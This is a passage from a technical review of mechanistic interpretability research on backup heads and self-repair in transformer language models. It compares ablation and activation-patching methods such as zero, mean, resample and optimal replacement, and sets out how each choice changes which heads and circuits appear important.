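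For GPT-2 small, with three primary heads and 141 candidates, the method needs 283 ablated runs over the prompts. With 48 prompts, this took 5.7 seconds on one GPU, and the same procedure took six minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. The harder requirement is that the researcher must supply the primary heads, because the method searches only for the heads that replace them.

### Recovering the known backups

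Gong and colleagues tested how well the ranking recovers the eight backups that Wang and colleagues found. They report ROC-AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

*AtP** (2024), by Kramár and colleagues, introduces one of the rival scores. Ordinary attribution patching, or AtP, estimates an ablation's effect by multiplying a head's activation by its gradient. If a later layer compensates for the head, the gradient through that layer can cancel the head's direct effect and make the head look unimportant. To correct for this, GradDrop repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute scores. Edin and colleagues' *GIM* (2025) also modifies the backward pass to account for interactions between components.

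| Score | Model state measured | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
| AtP* with GradDrop | Intact | 0.665 |
| Effect size after removing the name-movers | Ablated | 0.758 |
| Co-activation with the name-movers | Intact | 0.93 |
| Change in the AtP* score | Both | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |
| Change in direct effect on the answer | Both | 0.971 |

The low score for AtP* is consistent with GradDrop working as designed. GradDrop can reveal a working head whose effect later layers cancel, but a dormant backup has no effect to reveal. When Gong and colleagues calculated the AtP* score before and after removing the name-movers, the difference did almost as well as their own method. Most of the improvement therefore comes from comparing the model before and after the removal, whichever measure of importance they use.

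The change in direct effect scores even higher, but the comparison is partly circular because Wang and colleagues had used direct effects after a knockout to choose the eight backups. To avoid this, Gong and colleagues built another reference set without removing any heads. They looked for heads that attend to the correct name and copy names but contribute little in the intact model. They found five, three of which were among the original eight. On this new set, conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 and single ablation scored 0.444. This is useful support for conditional co-ablation, although five heads are very few for such a test.

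Co-activation measures how closely the size of a head's output rises and falls with that of the name-movers. Its score of 0.93, nearly as high as conditional co-ablation's, seems to partly reflect layer position, since all eight backups are in the last three layers, where the name-movers are too. When Gong and colleagues considered only heads in those layers, co-activation fell to 0.776, while their own method, conditional co-ablation, scored 0.909.

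When only eight of 141 candidates are known backups, a ranking can have a high ROC-AUC and still place many other heads near the top. The top eight contained four known backups, and the top 20 contained about six. Some of the others may be real backups that the original search missed, but the ranking alone cannot show this.

Rescaling by normalisation does not explain the result. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors at their values from the intact model, ROC-AUC rose to 0.983 and the known backups kept 81% of their growth.

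### What happens with the wrong primary set

The backups become more important in response to losing particular heads, and equally severe damage elsewhere does not reproduce this growth. Gong and colleagues tested this by searching 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name-movers in damage to the answer, effect on the output and average depth. They then ranked heads by how much their importance grew after each removal. When the matched sets were removed, this ranking identified the backups with an average ROC-AUC of about 0.40 on two new groups of prompts, compared with 0.944 and 0.934 when the name-movers were removed.

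The method handles an incomplete primary set better than one that contains unrelated heads. Supplying only one of the three name-movers still gave a score of 0.94. Adding one unrelated head to the full set lowered the score to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. This could be a problem for induction heads, because rankings based only on attention can include heads that contribute little to copying.

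### Removing both groups

Removing only the name-movers or only the backups makes the removed group look almost unnecessary. The losses below are drops in logit difference from the intact model's value of 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of single losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight known backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together caused a loss nearly twice the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. For a random set of the same size, the joint loss was close to the sum of the single losses.

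The interaction between the name-movers and their backups appears only when both groups are removed together. Removing the three name-movers reduces performance by slightly less than the sum of the drops from removing each one alone, and the same is true of the eight backups. If a researcher tested only the name-movers, they would appear to matter little and not to interact.

Even with all eleven heads removed, about half of the logit difference remains. The direct effects suggest that the eight backups accounted for only part of the repair. After the name-movers were removed, the backups' combined direct effect rose by 1.11, but that of the other 133 heads rose slightly more, by 1.17, from −0.77 to +0.39. Those 133 include the two negative name-movers, so weaker opposition from them probably accounts for some of that second rise, though Gong and colleagues do not say how much.

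When Gong and colleagues removed the name-movers together, the logit difference fell by 0.28, or 11% of its intact value, about twice the 5% that Wang and colleagues reported. Neither paper explains the gap, but a difference in method could. Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with averages, which preserved the signal that a name should come next, while Gong and colleagues replaced them with zeros, which removed it. Wang and colleagues had also tried zero ablation and found its results noisy.

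The other difference is that Wang and colleagues averaged over 15 sentence templates, while Gong and colleagues used one. The prompts could affect both the intact model's logit difference and how much the backups recover. No experiment has varied these two choices separately, so their relative importance is unknown. In another experiment by Gong and colleagues, zeroing the same three heads caused a drop of 0.23 instead of 0.28, so part of the gap may be variation between runs.

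### Freezing as a test of repair

A head can become more important after an ablation without restoring much of the lost behaviour. Gong and colleagues therefore removed the name-movers and applied their freezing test to the top eight heads from several rankings:

| Frozen heads | Further fall in logit difference | Known backups in the group |
|---|---|---|
| The eight known backups | 0.57 | 8 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.90 | 4 |
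| Largest effects after the removal | 0.03 | 1 |
| Co-activation | 1.97 | 3 |
| AtP* with GradDrop | 1.36 | 0 |
| Random heads | 0.27 | 0.25 |

The known backups account for some of the repair. The name-movers had directly contributed 2.52 to the logit difference, but removing them lowered it by only 0.28, so the total repair was about 2.24. Freezing the known backups undid roughly a quarter of that repair, and that fraction understates their share if other heads compensated for the freezing.

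The AtP* group contains none of the eight known backups, yet freezing it did more than twice as much damage as freezing all eight. One likely reason is that freezing also stops counteracting heads such as L10H7 from reducing their opposition. L10H7 repeatedly appeared in the top eight when heads were ranked by change in direct effect, and the damage from freezing that group was 1.62.

Freezing is therefore a good way to test whether a group's response matters, but it doesn't reliably show whether the group's members are backups, because a counterweight can also produce much of the repair. A researcher also needs to know what each head contributed before the ablation.

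### When a circuit is complete

Backups also make it harder to judge whether researchers have found all of a circuit, the set of components that carries out a behaviour. The usual test is faithfulness, in which researchers ablate everything outside the proposed circuit and check whether what remains performs like the full model. Wang and colleagues point out that if a model contains two identical circuits in parallel, either one can pass this test alone, so researchers may never notice the other.

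They therefore proposed a test of completeness. If a circuit is complete, removing any group of its heads, *K*, should leave performance similar to that of the full model with *K* removed. The difference in performance is the incompleteness score. If the circuit lacks the backups for *K*, it will fail when *K* is removed, while the full model will still be able to do the task.

Their full circuit had 26 heads, including the backups and negative name-movers, and its logit difference was 0.46 below the model's. A simpler circuit without the backups and negative name-movers differed from the model by only 0.1. The simpler circuit was at least as faithful by this measure, but it did much worse when they removed whole classes of heads, such as the name-movers.

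The 26-head circuit did well when the researchers removed random groups of heads or whole classes. However, they also ran a greedy search that added heads to *K* one at a time to maximize incompleteness. It found groups with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. These groups mixed heads from different classes and had no obvious interpretation. Adding the known backups to the circuit therefore fixed the failure the researchers had anticipated but left others.

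Gong and colleagues used a narrower version of this test. They compared how much the full model and the circuit each lose when the name-movers are removed. The difference was 0.47 for a circuit without backups, 0.30 with the known backups, and 0.24 with the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest. (The paper's abstract instead gives a fall from 0.75 to 0.21, which does not match its main text or tables.)

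Adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal reduced the difference to 0.18, the smallest of any result, but only one of the eight was a known backup. A smaller difference therefore does not prove that the added heads are the right ones, because the circuit may lose about as much as the full model for different reasons.

To check this, they removed the name-movers together with each set of eight heads and compared the result with a target, the model with the name-movers and the known backups removed. The logit difference was off by an average of 0.99 per prompt for the heads from conditional co-ablation and 1.24 for random heads. This is a weak result, because the average logit difference after removing only the name-movers was already within about 1.02 of the target, so also removing the selected heads brought it little or no closer. The full output distribution gave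 better evidence. Its divergence from the target was 0.17 for the selected heads and 0.47 for random ones.

### Gradual removal

Calling these heads "dormant" suggests that they switch on when the name-movers fail. Gong and colleagues tested this by scaling down the name-movers' outputs in steps.

| Share of the name-movers' output removed | Logit difference | Size of the backups' output, relative to intact | Further loss from removing a backup |
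|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.583 | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 2.502 | 1.038 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 2.441 | 1.077 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 2.398 | 1.114 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 2.357 | 1.150 | 0.104 |

Both measures of the backup heads rise in nearly equal steps. The heads' outputs are only 15% larger at the end than at the start, so they were writing plenty to the residual stream all along, but what they wrote had little effect on the answer.

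This fits the claim by Ahmad and colleagues that later components respond in proportion to the lost signal and that nothing switches on. It does not support their claim that self-repair comes from weaker opposition to the right answer, because the backups as a group already pushed the output towards the right name in the intact model and pushed it further after the ablation.

A backup can also be completely dormant in the intact model and still respond gradually, with no threshold at which it switches on. In the formula with *q* and *b*, its effect is (1 − *q*)*w*, which rises linearly from zero as *q* falls from 1 to 0.

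The figures are averages, which could hide abrupt changes. If a head switched on abruptly, but after a 20% reduction on one prompt and an 80% reduction on another, the average over many prompts would still rise smoothly. Plotting individual heads on individual prompts would test this, but neither group of researchers reports such a plot for the name-copying backups.

The two studies' results for L10H6 also seem to conflict. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup because its direct effect tripled from 0.07 to 0.21 after the removal. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, it hardly responded. However, they measured total effects and varied only two of the three name-movers, so the third may have carried enough of the signal to keep L10H6 from responding.

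Their true/false experiment shows how this could happen. In models where two neurons carried the verdict, weakening both produced a larger response from later components than weakening either one. When the weakening was slight, the joint response exceeded the sum of the separate responses. Ahmad and colleagues attribute this to the untouched neuron carrying part of the signal when only one is weakened. If induction heads behave similarly, removing one of several parallel heads may barely affect their backups, so the search should start by removing the whole group.

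### Grouping heads before removing them

A researcher without a primary set could look for heads that are active together and ablate them as a group. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, tests this approach in three models with at most about a billion active parameters. For each prompt, he records how strongly each head focuses on any single token. He clusters heads that tend to focus strongly during the same prompts, removes one cluster, and compares the damage with that from removing each of five random groups of the same size.

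Removing clusters of heads from the two ordinary models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, did more damage than removing random groups in all four tests, although one result was weak. In OLMo, removing ten early heads lowered accuracy on ordinary text from 27.8% to 10.4%. The third model, OLMoE-1B-7B, is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. Removing a cluster of 22 of its heads improved the predictions, so the heads' statistical relationship did not make them a circuit for the task.

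Two of the tests used induction prompts, but the intact OLMo model got only 1% of those prompts right. There was hardly any copying for the ablation to disrupt, so these tests provide little evidence about induction.

Xu also found that removing nine heads in Pythia lowered the correct token's logit by 3.0 on ordinary text but raised the loss by only 0.05. He interprets this as a sign of redundancy and suggests that later components partly reconstructed the missing output. A simpler explanation is that most of the other logits fell by a similar amount, which would leave the probabilities nearly unchanged. Xu tracked the raw logit instead of a logit difference, so his result cannot distinguish a shared shift from repair.

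Ye's *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) likewise uses joint ablation to expose redundancy that single-component scores miss. Removing several heads at once can show that they matter together, but to identify which heads replace which, a researcher still has to compare a head's effect with and without the others.

### Induction heads in eight other models

Gong and colleagues applied their method to induction in eight models from six families. In each model, they ranked heads by attention on 32 repeated random sequences and took the top four induction heads as the primary set. They then used 16 more sequences to choose ten further heads by conditional co-ablation. Finally, they removed all 14 heads and measured the fall in the log-probability of the repeated tokens on 64 new sequences.

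Each value in the table is that fall divided by the average fall after removing the same four heads along with ten random ones, so a value of 2 means the fall was twice as large. The "Next induction heads" column uses the ten heads that follow the top four in the model's own induction ranking.

| Model | Conditional co-ablation | Next induction heads | Single ablation | AtP* | Co-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
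| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 1.91 | 2.04 | 1.89 | 1.95 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 4.87 | 6.56 | 4.41 | 4.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.74 | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.49 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 6.94 | 8.76 | 7.68 | 3.99 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.50 | 2.74 | 2.12 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.46 | 3.68 | 3.15 | 22.36 | 1.46 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 4.05 | 2.55 | 3.52 | 2.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.89 | 1.84 | 3.82 | 2.11 | 3.82 |

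The heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than random ones in all eight models. This is good evidence that the copying left after removing four induction heads depends on particular other heads, but random heads are an easy comparison. Conditional co-ablation beat the next induction heads in only five models and lost to plain single ablation in three. Averaged over the six families, AtP* did slightly better, at 6.86 against 6.70. Qwen raises both averages a lot, and without it conditional co-ablation averages 3.55.

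The test also doesn't show that the ten heads are backups. Suppose removing the four primary heads lowers log-probability by 1.0, and removing ten more heads lowers it by a further 0.1 if they are random or 2.0 if they are parallel induction heads. The ratio of total damage is then 3.0/1.1, or about 2.7, even if none of the parallel heads changed its behaviour. Heads that supply the induction heads with input could produce the same result. Gong and colleagues used growth to choose the heads but report only the combined damage, so readers can't tell from the table how much of it came from removing heads that had taken over.

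The size of the ratio in Qwen also calls for caution. Two methods found ten heads whose removal was more than 22 times as damaging as removing random ones, while removing the next ten induction heads was only 3.68 times as damaging. The first ten may be essential to induction specifically or to the model generally. Measuring loss on ordinary text would help distinguish these possibilities, but the comparison does not include that measurement.

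In GPT-2 small, the correlation between growth and measured repair is low on average but varies by kind of head. It was 0.193 for induction heads and 0.204 for name-movers, but only 0.066 for the heads that steer the name-movers away from the wrong name and 0.030 for heads that detect repeated tokens.

A correlation of 0.193 is weak. It may understate the method's usefulness, because most heads probably repair almost nothing and their order is mostly noise, while a researcher cares mainly about the top few. But it is too low to justify treating a high-ranking head as a backup without freezing it. For induction, researchers can best use the ranking as a shortlist, removing the primary heads, freezing each candidate in turn, and checking whether its contribution to the copied token has grown.

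## Choosing what replaces the removed activity

An ablation has to replace a head's output with some value, because a transformer cannot run with that output missing. In the experiments described so far, Gong and colleagues used zeros, Crosbie and Shutova used averages over ordinary text, and McGrath and colleagues used outputs from other prompts. The same head can look essential with one replacement and dispensable with another, because each replacement removes different information and some also add misleading information.

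### One head, five replacements

We can treat an induction head's output at position 6 of the earlier sequence, *lamp river coat seven lamp river*, as having three parts. The first is constant and appears on all text. The second signals that the head has found a match. The third raises the score of the token to be copied, *coat*. Real heads do not divide so neatly, but the simplification makes the replacements easier to compare.

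For resample ablation, we need a donor, another sequence that supplies the replacement output. The donor *Moon paper salt green moon paper* keeps the repeat, and its correct next token is *salt*. The donor *Moon paper salt green door cloud* breaks the repeat, because *cloud* has not occurred before. With either donor, we replace the head's output at position 6 of the original sequence with its output at position 6 of the donor. The numbers below are invented.

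| Value put in | Constant part | Match signal | Token promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact head) | 2 | 1 | *coat* |
| Zeros | 0 | 0 | None |
| Average over ordinary text, with a match at one position in ten | 2 | 0.1 | Many, each very slightly |
| Average over repeated sequences | 2 | 1 | Many, each very slightly |
| Donor that breaks the repeat | 2 | 0 | None in particular |
| Donor that keeps the repeat | 2 | 1 | *salt* |

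All five replacements remove the push towards *coat*. The donor that breaks the repeat also removes the match signal, so later components that use this signal will respond too, perhaps including the repetition neurons that Doan and colleagues studied. The donor that keeps the repeat preserves the match signal and changes only which token the head copies, so it is the better choice for testing whether the head carries the identity of the answer.

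However, the donor that keeps the repeat also promotes a wrong answer, *salt*. Suppose the head adds 3 to the logit of whichever token it copies, parallel heads add another 3 to *coat*, and the only candidates are *coat*, *seven* and *salt*. The intact model gives *coat* a probability of 99.5%. With the donor that breaks the repeat, this falls to 91%. With the donor that keeps it, *coat* and *salt* tie at 49% each. In both cases the head no longer adds to the logit of *coat*, so the further drop from 91% to 49% comes entirely from the 3 it adds to the logit of *salt*.

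The choice of logit difference matters here too. The gap between *coat* and *seven* falls by 3 with either donor, but the gap between *coat* and *salt* falls by 3 with the first donor and 6 with the second. A researcher who compares the right answer with the donor's answer will therefore measure twice the head's contribution.

### How zeros, averages and donors mislead

Zero ablation tests how the model performs when a head writes nothing. If the head normally always writes something, later layers have learned to work with the constant part of its output. Without that part, they may receive inputs outside their normal range and fail for reasons unrelated to induction. Doan and colleagues, who set the heads' attention weights to zero, conclude that Llama-3.1-8B is difficult to control by ablating heads because the model breaks so easily. Repeating the experiment with averages would show how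 much of that fragility came from using zeros.

Olsson and colleagues also caution that, in models with MLPs, it is harder to infer a head's importance from the effect of removing it. In a model made only of attention layers, in-context learning is essentially a sum of contributions from different heads. In a model with MLPs, it can also come from interactions between the heads and the MLPs. They conclude from their knockouts that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning in small attention-only models, but they call the evidence for models with MLPs only suggestive.

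Mean ablation keeps the constant part of the head's output and removes what varies between inputs, so it tests whether the model needs that output to depend on the input. What counts as varying depends on the reference data. In the example, an average over ordinary text almost removes the match signal, while an average over repeated sequences leaves it at full strength. Both experiments would be called mean ablation, but only the first would show whether later components need the signal that the text is repeating.

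An average can also be a value that the head never produces. In the example, the match signal is 1 when the head finds a match and 0 when it does not, so later layers have never received the average of 0.1. The average over repeated sequences is also unusual, because it indicates a definite match but no particular token.

Resample ablation avoids unrealistic values by replacing the head's output with one it produced on another prompt, the donor. That output is realistic on its own but can conflict with the rest of the model, as when one head promotes *salt* while parallel heads promote *coat*. The result also depends on the donor, so researchers need many draws and should decide beforehand whether to take them from repeated sequences, ordinary text or a mixture. On tasks with only two answers, about half the donors will share the original prompt's answer and barely change the signal, as Ahmad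 and colleagues explain in their analysis of doses.

### The constant that does the least harm

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that later layers needed. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which may make the model treat its input as if it were a different input, or give later layers a combination they never encountered in training. The false support for *salt* is spoofing. Li and Janson want to estimate a component's importance by measuring deletion with as little spoofing as possible.

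Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output with a constant, the same for every input, chosen to do the least harm. If *M*(*x*) is the intact model's output on input *x*, *M*(*x*, *a*) is its output with the component fixed at *a*, and *L* measures how far apart the two outputs are, then

best constant = the *a* that minimises the average of *L*(*M*(*x*, *a*), *M*(*x*)) over all inputs *x* in the task

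No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less harm on average than the best constant. Zero and mean ablation each use one particular constant, so they can at most match it. Resampling from randomly chosen inputs uses a different value each time, so it averages the harm done by many constants, and that average cannot be lower than the harm done by the best one.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. An induction head outputs 12 at the 10% of positions where it finds a match and 2 elsewhere, so its mean output is 3. A later neuron switches on whenever this value is above 2.5. Mean ablation therefore turns the neuron on everywhere, which is wrong at 90% of positions. Resampling is wrong at 18%, because the original and donor positions differ in whether they have a match 18% of the time. A constant of 2 is wrong only at the 10% of positions with a match. No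 replacement that ignores the input can do better, so that 10% is deletion, and the additional error from mean ablation and resampling is spoofing.

No formula gives the best constant for a real model, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. They tested this method on every attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small, using the name-copying task. They also tested counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from the same sentence with different names. They consider it the best of the earlier methods where suitable sentences exist.

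| Replacement | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of damage under this method (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation and two thirds of the damage from mean ablation was avoidable. The correlations matter more for ranking heads, because zero ablation changed the size of the effects and, to a considerable extent, which components looked important.

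Optimal ablation is still a poor way to find out whether the intact model uses a head that has backups. The method replaces the head's output with the constant that lets the model perform best, and every later component can respond to the change. If backup heads can take over, the measured damage will be small even when the intact model relies on the head. A low score therefore shows only that the model can perform well without the head's information.

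The constant also depends on the task. On repeated random tokens, it cannot supply the answer, because the answer changes with every sequence. On a task with only the labels "Foo" and "Bar", a constant could reduce the apparent damage without detecting any pattern, by correcting a general shift towards one label, such as the shift towards "Bar" that Doan and colleagues saw. Li and Janson did not test induction on repeated tokens, so we do not know how much of the damage reported for induction heads is avoidable.

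### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

Resample ablation is a form of activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. It replaces an activation in a clean run, where the model answers correctly, with one from a corrupted run, where the prompt has been changed and the answer is different. Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, restoring clean activations one at a time in the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the first direction noising and the second denoising. Noising tests whether an activation is necessary for the model's behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore that behaviour.

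Restoring works differently for early and late heads, and the result depends on where the corruption is. Suppose that a model has one previous-token head and one induction head, and that we corrupt *lamp river coat seven lamp river* in three ways:

| Corrupted sequence | Restore the previous-token head at position 3 | Restore the induction head at position 6 |
|---|---|---|
| *lamp cloud coat seven lamp river* | *coat* returns | *coat* returns |
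| *lamp river coat seven lamp cloud* | Nothing changes | *coat* returns |
| *lamp cloud coat seven lamp moon* | *coat* does not return | *coat* returns |

In the first sequence, the model no longer has a record that *river* came before *coat*. Restoring the previous-token head puts that record back, and the induction head's query matches it. In the second, the record is still there, so there is nothing to restore. In the third, restoring the previous-token head adds the record of *river*, but the induction head's query matches *moon*.

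Restoring the induction head's saved output works every time because that output comes from a run in which everything before the head was working. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Restoring the circuit's last neuron alone brings back the answer, even though an earlier head is also necessary. A successful restoration therefore does not show that the researcher has found the whole mechanism.

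The choice of which words to change also affects which heads are found in practice. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restored single heads in GPT-2 small on the name-copying task. When they corrupted only the second mention of the repeated name, they missed most of the three name-mover heads. When they corrupted the first mention and the other name, nearly every version of the method found all three.

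### Why each direction misses what the other finds

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two components that feed a third, which needs both inputs if the connection is an AND but only one if it is an OR. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) shows that an OR can come from ReLU, a common function in neural networks that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. If *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y*) is 1 whenever at least one of them is 1.

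In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen and colleagues build all three of their gates in a tiny model with two heads. In the AND and OR versions, each head writes 1. In the ADDER version, head A writes 1 and head B writes 1.5. If *s* is the sum of what the heads write, the outputs are:

| Gate | Formula | Both heads | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(*s* − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
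| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − *s*) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | ReLU(*s*) | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Corrupting starts with both heads working and removes one. Removing either head lowers the AND output from 1 to 0, so the researcher finds both. The OR output stays at 1, so neither head seems to matter. Restoring starts with neither head working and adds one. Adding either head raises the OR output from 0 to 1 but leaves the AND output at 0. For the ADDER, the researcher finds both heads with either method.

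Automated methods can make the OR case more confusing. ACDC, the search method introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery*, tests connections one at a time and removes those whose removal has little effect. If it tests head A first, it removes A because B can still produce the output. The output then depends on B, so ACDC keeps B. Reversing the order keeps A and removes B. A researcher who runs the search once could easily conclude that the model has one important induction head when it has two interchangeable ones. Methods that use gradients to estimate each connection's effect, with every other connection intact, miss both heads.

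Parallel induction heads can look like an OR gate even when their contributions add up. In the earlier example, three heads each add 3 to the logit difference between *coat* and *seven*. Removing one head from the intact model lowers the probability of *coat* by about a quarter of a percentage point. Restoring one in a corrupted run, where the two words start level, raises that probability from 50% to 95%. Judged by probability, one head is almost sufficient and no single head is necessary. Both interventions change the logit difference by 3, so by that measure the same heads form an ADDER.

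A similar problem affects the evidence for AND connections. When Zhang and Nanda restored several adjacent MLP layers together in a test of factual recall, the largest effect was 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum of the separate effects, depending on how many layers they restored. The layers may have been doing something jointly that none could do alone, but the effects were measured in probability, where the joint effect can exceed the sum even if the layers' contributions to the logits just add.

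Restoring also works less well for backups that change what they write. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, and the tiny OR model fits backups that write the answer whether or not it is needed. The known backups in GPT-2 small fit this description only partly. In a clean run, they write at about a third of the strength they reach once the name-movers are gone, so restoring their clean outputs would understate what they can do. A backup that was completely inactive in the clean run would have no useful output to restore.

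### Gates among the heads of GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues use the blind spots to sort connections. They search for a circuit twice, once by corrupting and once by restoring. Connections found only by corrupting count as AND, those found only by restoring count as OR, and those found both ways count as ADDER. The two circuits need to be about the same size, because if the corrupting search keeps many more connections than the restoring search, some ADDER connections will wrongly count as AND.

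To check the labels, they removed either one or two inputs to the same component in GPT-2 small and measured how far the output distribution moved, repeating this 30 times per component. For AND connections, removing two inputs did about as much damage as removing one. For OR connections, removing one did very little. For ADDER connections, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one. The sorting partly guarantees these results, but they do show that the labels describe how the connections behave under joint removal.

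In the name-copying circuit, an induction head's inputs from a previous-token head and from a head that detects repeated tokens form an AND gate. The outputs of several induction heads form an OR gate at a later head that steers the name-movers away from the repeated name. If these gate labels are right, knocking out a single induction head should do little, because the later head can get the same information from another induction head. Knocking out a previous-token head should do more, unless another previous-token head supplies the same input.

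The gates do not show whether any head changes its behaviour after a removal. Induction heads that work in parallel, with no repair, would form the same OR gate. Chen and colleagues also measure the divergence between output distributions, which can make additive contributions look interchangeable when the model is very confident, as in the example with three heads.

The sorting makes circuit searches more repeatable. Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted how many connections differed between pairs of them. They did this for ordinary searches, which use only corruption, and for searches that combine both directions. The table shows how many more connections differed under the ordinary search on the name-copying task.

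| Connections in circuit | ACDC | Gradient estimate (EAP) | Learned mask (EdgePruning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

The same was true on two other tasks. This is consistent with an ordinary search picking one member of each OR gate more or less at random. EAP finds no OR connections when it uses only corruption, so its repeatability has the least room to improve.

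Combining corrupting and restoring hardly changed how well the circuits reproduced the model's behaviour, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the advantage of combining them hard to demonstrate. Their theory predicts this result, because a circuit that leaves out redundant members can still match the intact model. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), which studies how well such circuits hold up after further training, uses the same combination.

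### How far the choice can change a result

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting the repeated name in the name-copying task. The first replaced the name's second mention with the other name in the sentence, giving another normal prompt with a different answer. The second added strong random noise to the vector representing that mention. They restored one head at a time over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average.

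Using the replaced name detected neither of the two heads that recognise repeated tokens. Using noise detected one of them on two of the three measures. Every combination of corruption and measure detected only one of the two induction heads. Missing the other could reflect overlap between the heads, a weak effect or the strict threshold.

They also found signs that noise disrupts the model itself as well as removing information. On clean prompts, the name-movers give 58% of their attention to the correct name. After the name replacement, they attend in the same way, but with the two names' roles swapped. Under noise, they give 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the heads that normally steer the name-movers recovered the whole logit difference after a name replacement (104%), but only 49% after noise. On factual questions in the larger GPT-2 XL, noise made the most important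 MLP layers look two to five times as important as word replacement did.

Scores for whole circuits are at least as sensitive to the ablation method. Wang and colleagues reported that their name-copying circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference when they replaced all activity outside it with averages. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports scores from below 0% to above 100% for the same circuit under other reasonable methods. Removing individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only for ablations of whole heads.

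Even the number of sentences used to calculate the averages affected the score. Wang and colleagues had used about seven for each sentence template, and Miller and colleagues found that the score kept rising as they used more. Results also varied greatly from prompt to prompt, so a good average score could hide many prompts on which the circuit performed badly. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same set of choices.

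Li and Janson found that the replacement also affects how small a circuit can be and still seem sufficient. They searched for name-copying circuits with 1,000 connections and measured how much each circuit's output differed from the full model's. When they replaced the activity outside the circuit with optimal constants, the difference was 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with averages, and 88% lower than with resampling. A circuit may therefore look incomplete largely because the values inserted outside it interfere with its output.

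The choice of replacement can change which circuit counts as correct. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm is known exactly. The transformer calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only position numbers, which the model uses but which are the same for every input of the same length. Resampling therefore leaves them unchanged and makes the connection seem unnecessary, while zero ablation removes them and makes it seem essential. Three automated search methods had failed to recover the correct circuit perfectly when researchers defined it by zero ablation, but all three succeeded when Miller and colleagues defined it by resampling, the kind of ablation the methods used.

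Induction experiments in GPT-2 could run into the same problem. Olsson and colleagues' evidence suggests that an earlier head can pass the position of the first *river* to the induction head. In both *lamp river coat seven lamp river* and *moon paper salt green moon paper*, the last word first appears at position 2. If we replace the earlier head's output with its output from the second sequence, the position stays the same, the induction head still finds *coat*, and the earlier head looks irrelevant. Using donor sequences with copies of different lengths would avoid this, as would averaging over positions as well as prompts, which Richard Zhe Wang did in his experiments on communities of heads.

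Most of these comparisons used GPT-2 models, and there is still no standard replacement in newer work. In 2026, Gong and colleagues still replaced the removed activity with zeros, which may partly explain why knocking out the name-movers did more damage in their experiment than in the original one.

### Compensation under resampling

Better replacement values reduce spoofing but do not prevent self-repair. Later components can respond to the loss of a head's information whether the researcher substitutes zeros, an average or a realistic output from another text. Much of the main evidence for self-repair comes from resampling, which McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda both used, so self-repair is not just an artefact of zero ablation.

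Heimersheim and Nanda are not very worried about repair, noting that if it restores 70% of a component's effect, the remaining 30% of a large effect is usually still visible. That is reasonable for a first search through a model, but less reassuring for an induction head that has several parallel partners and may make only a modest contribution itself. It is also less reassuring for the smaller Pythia models, where Gupta and colleagues found that repair exceeded the direct contribution of the removed heads.

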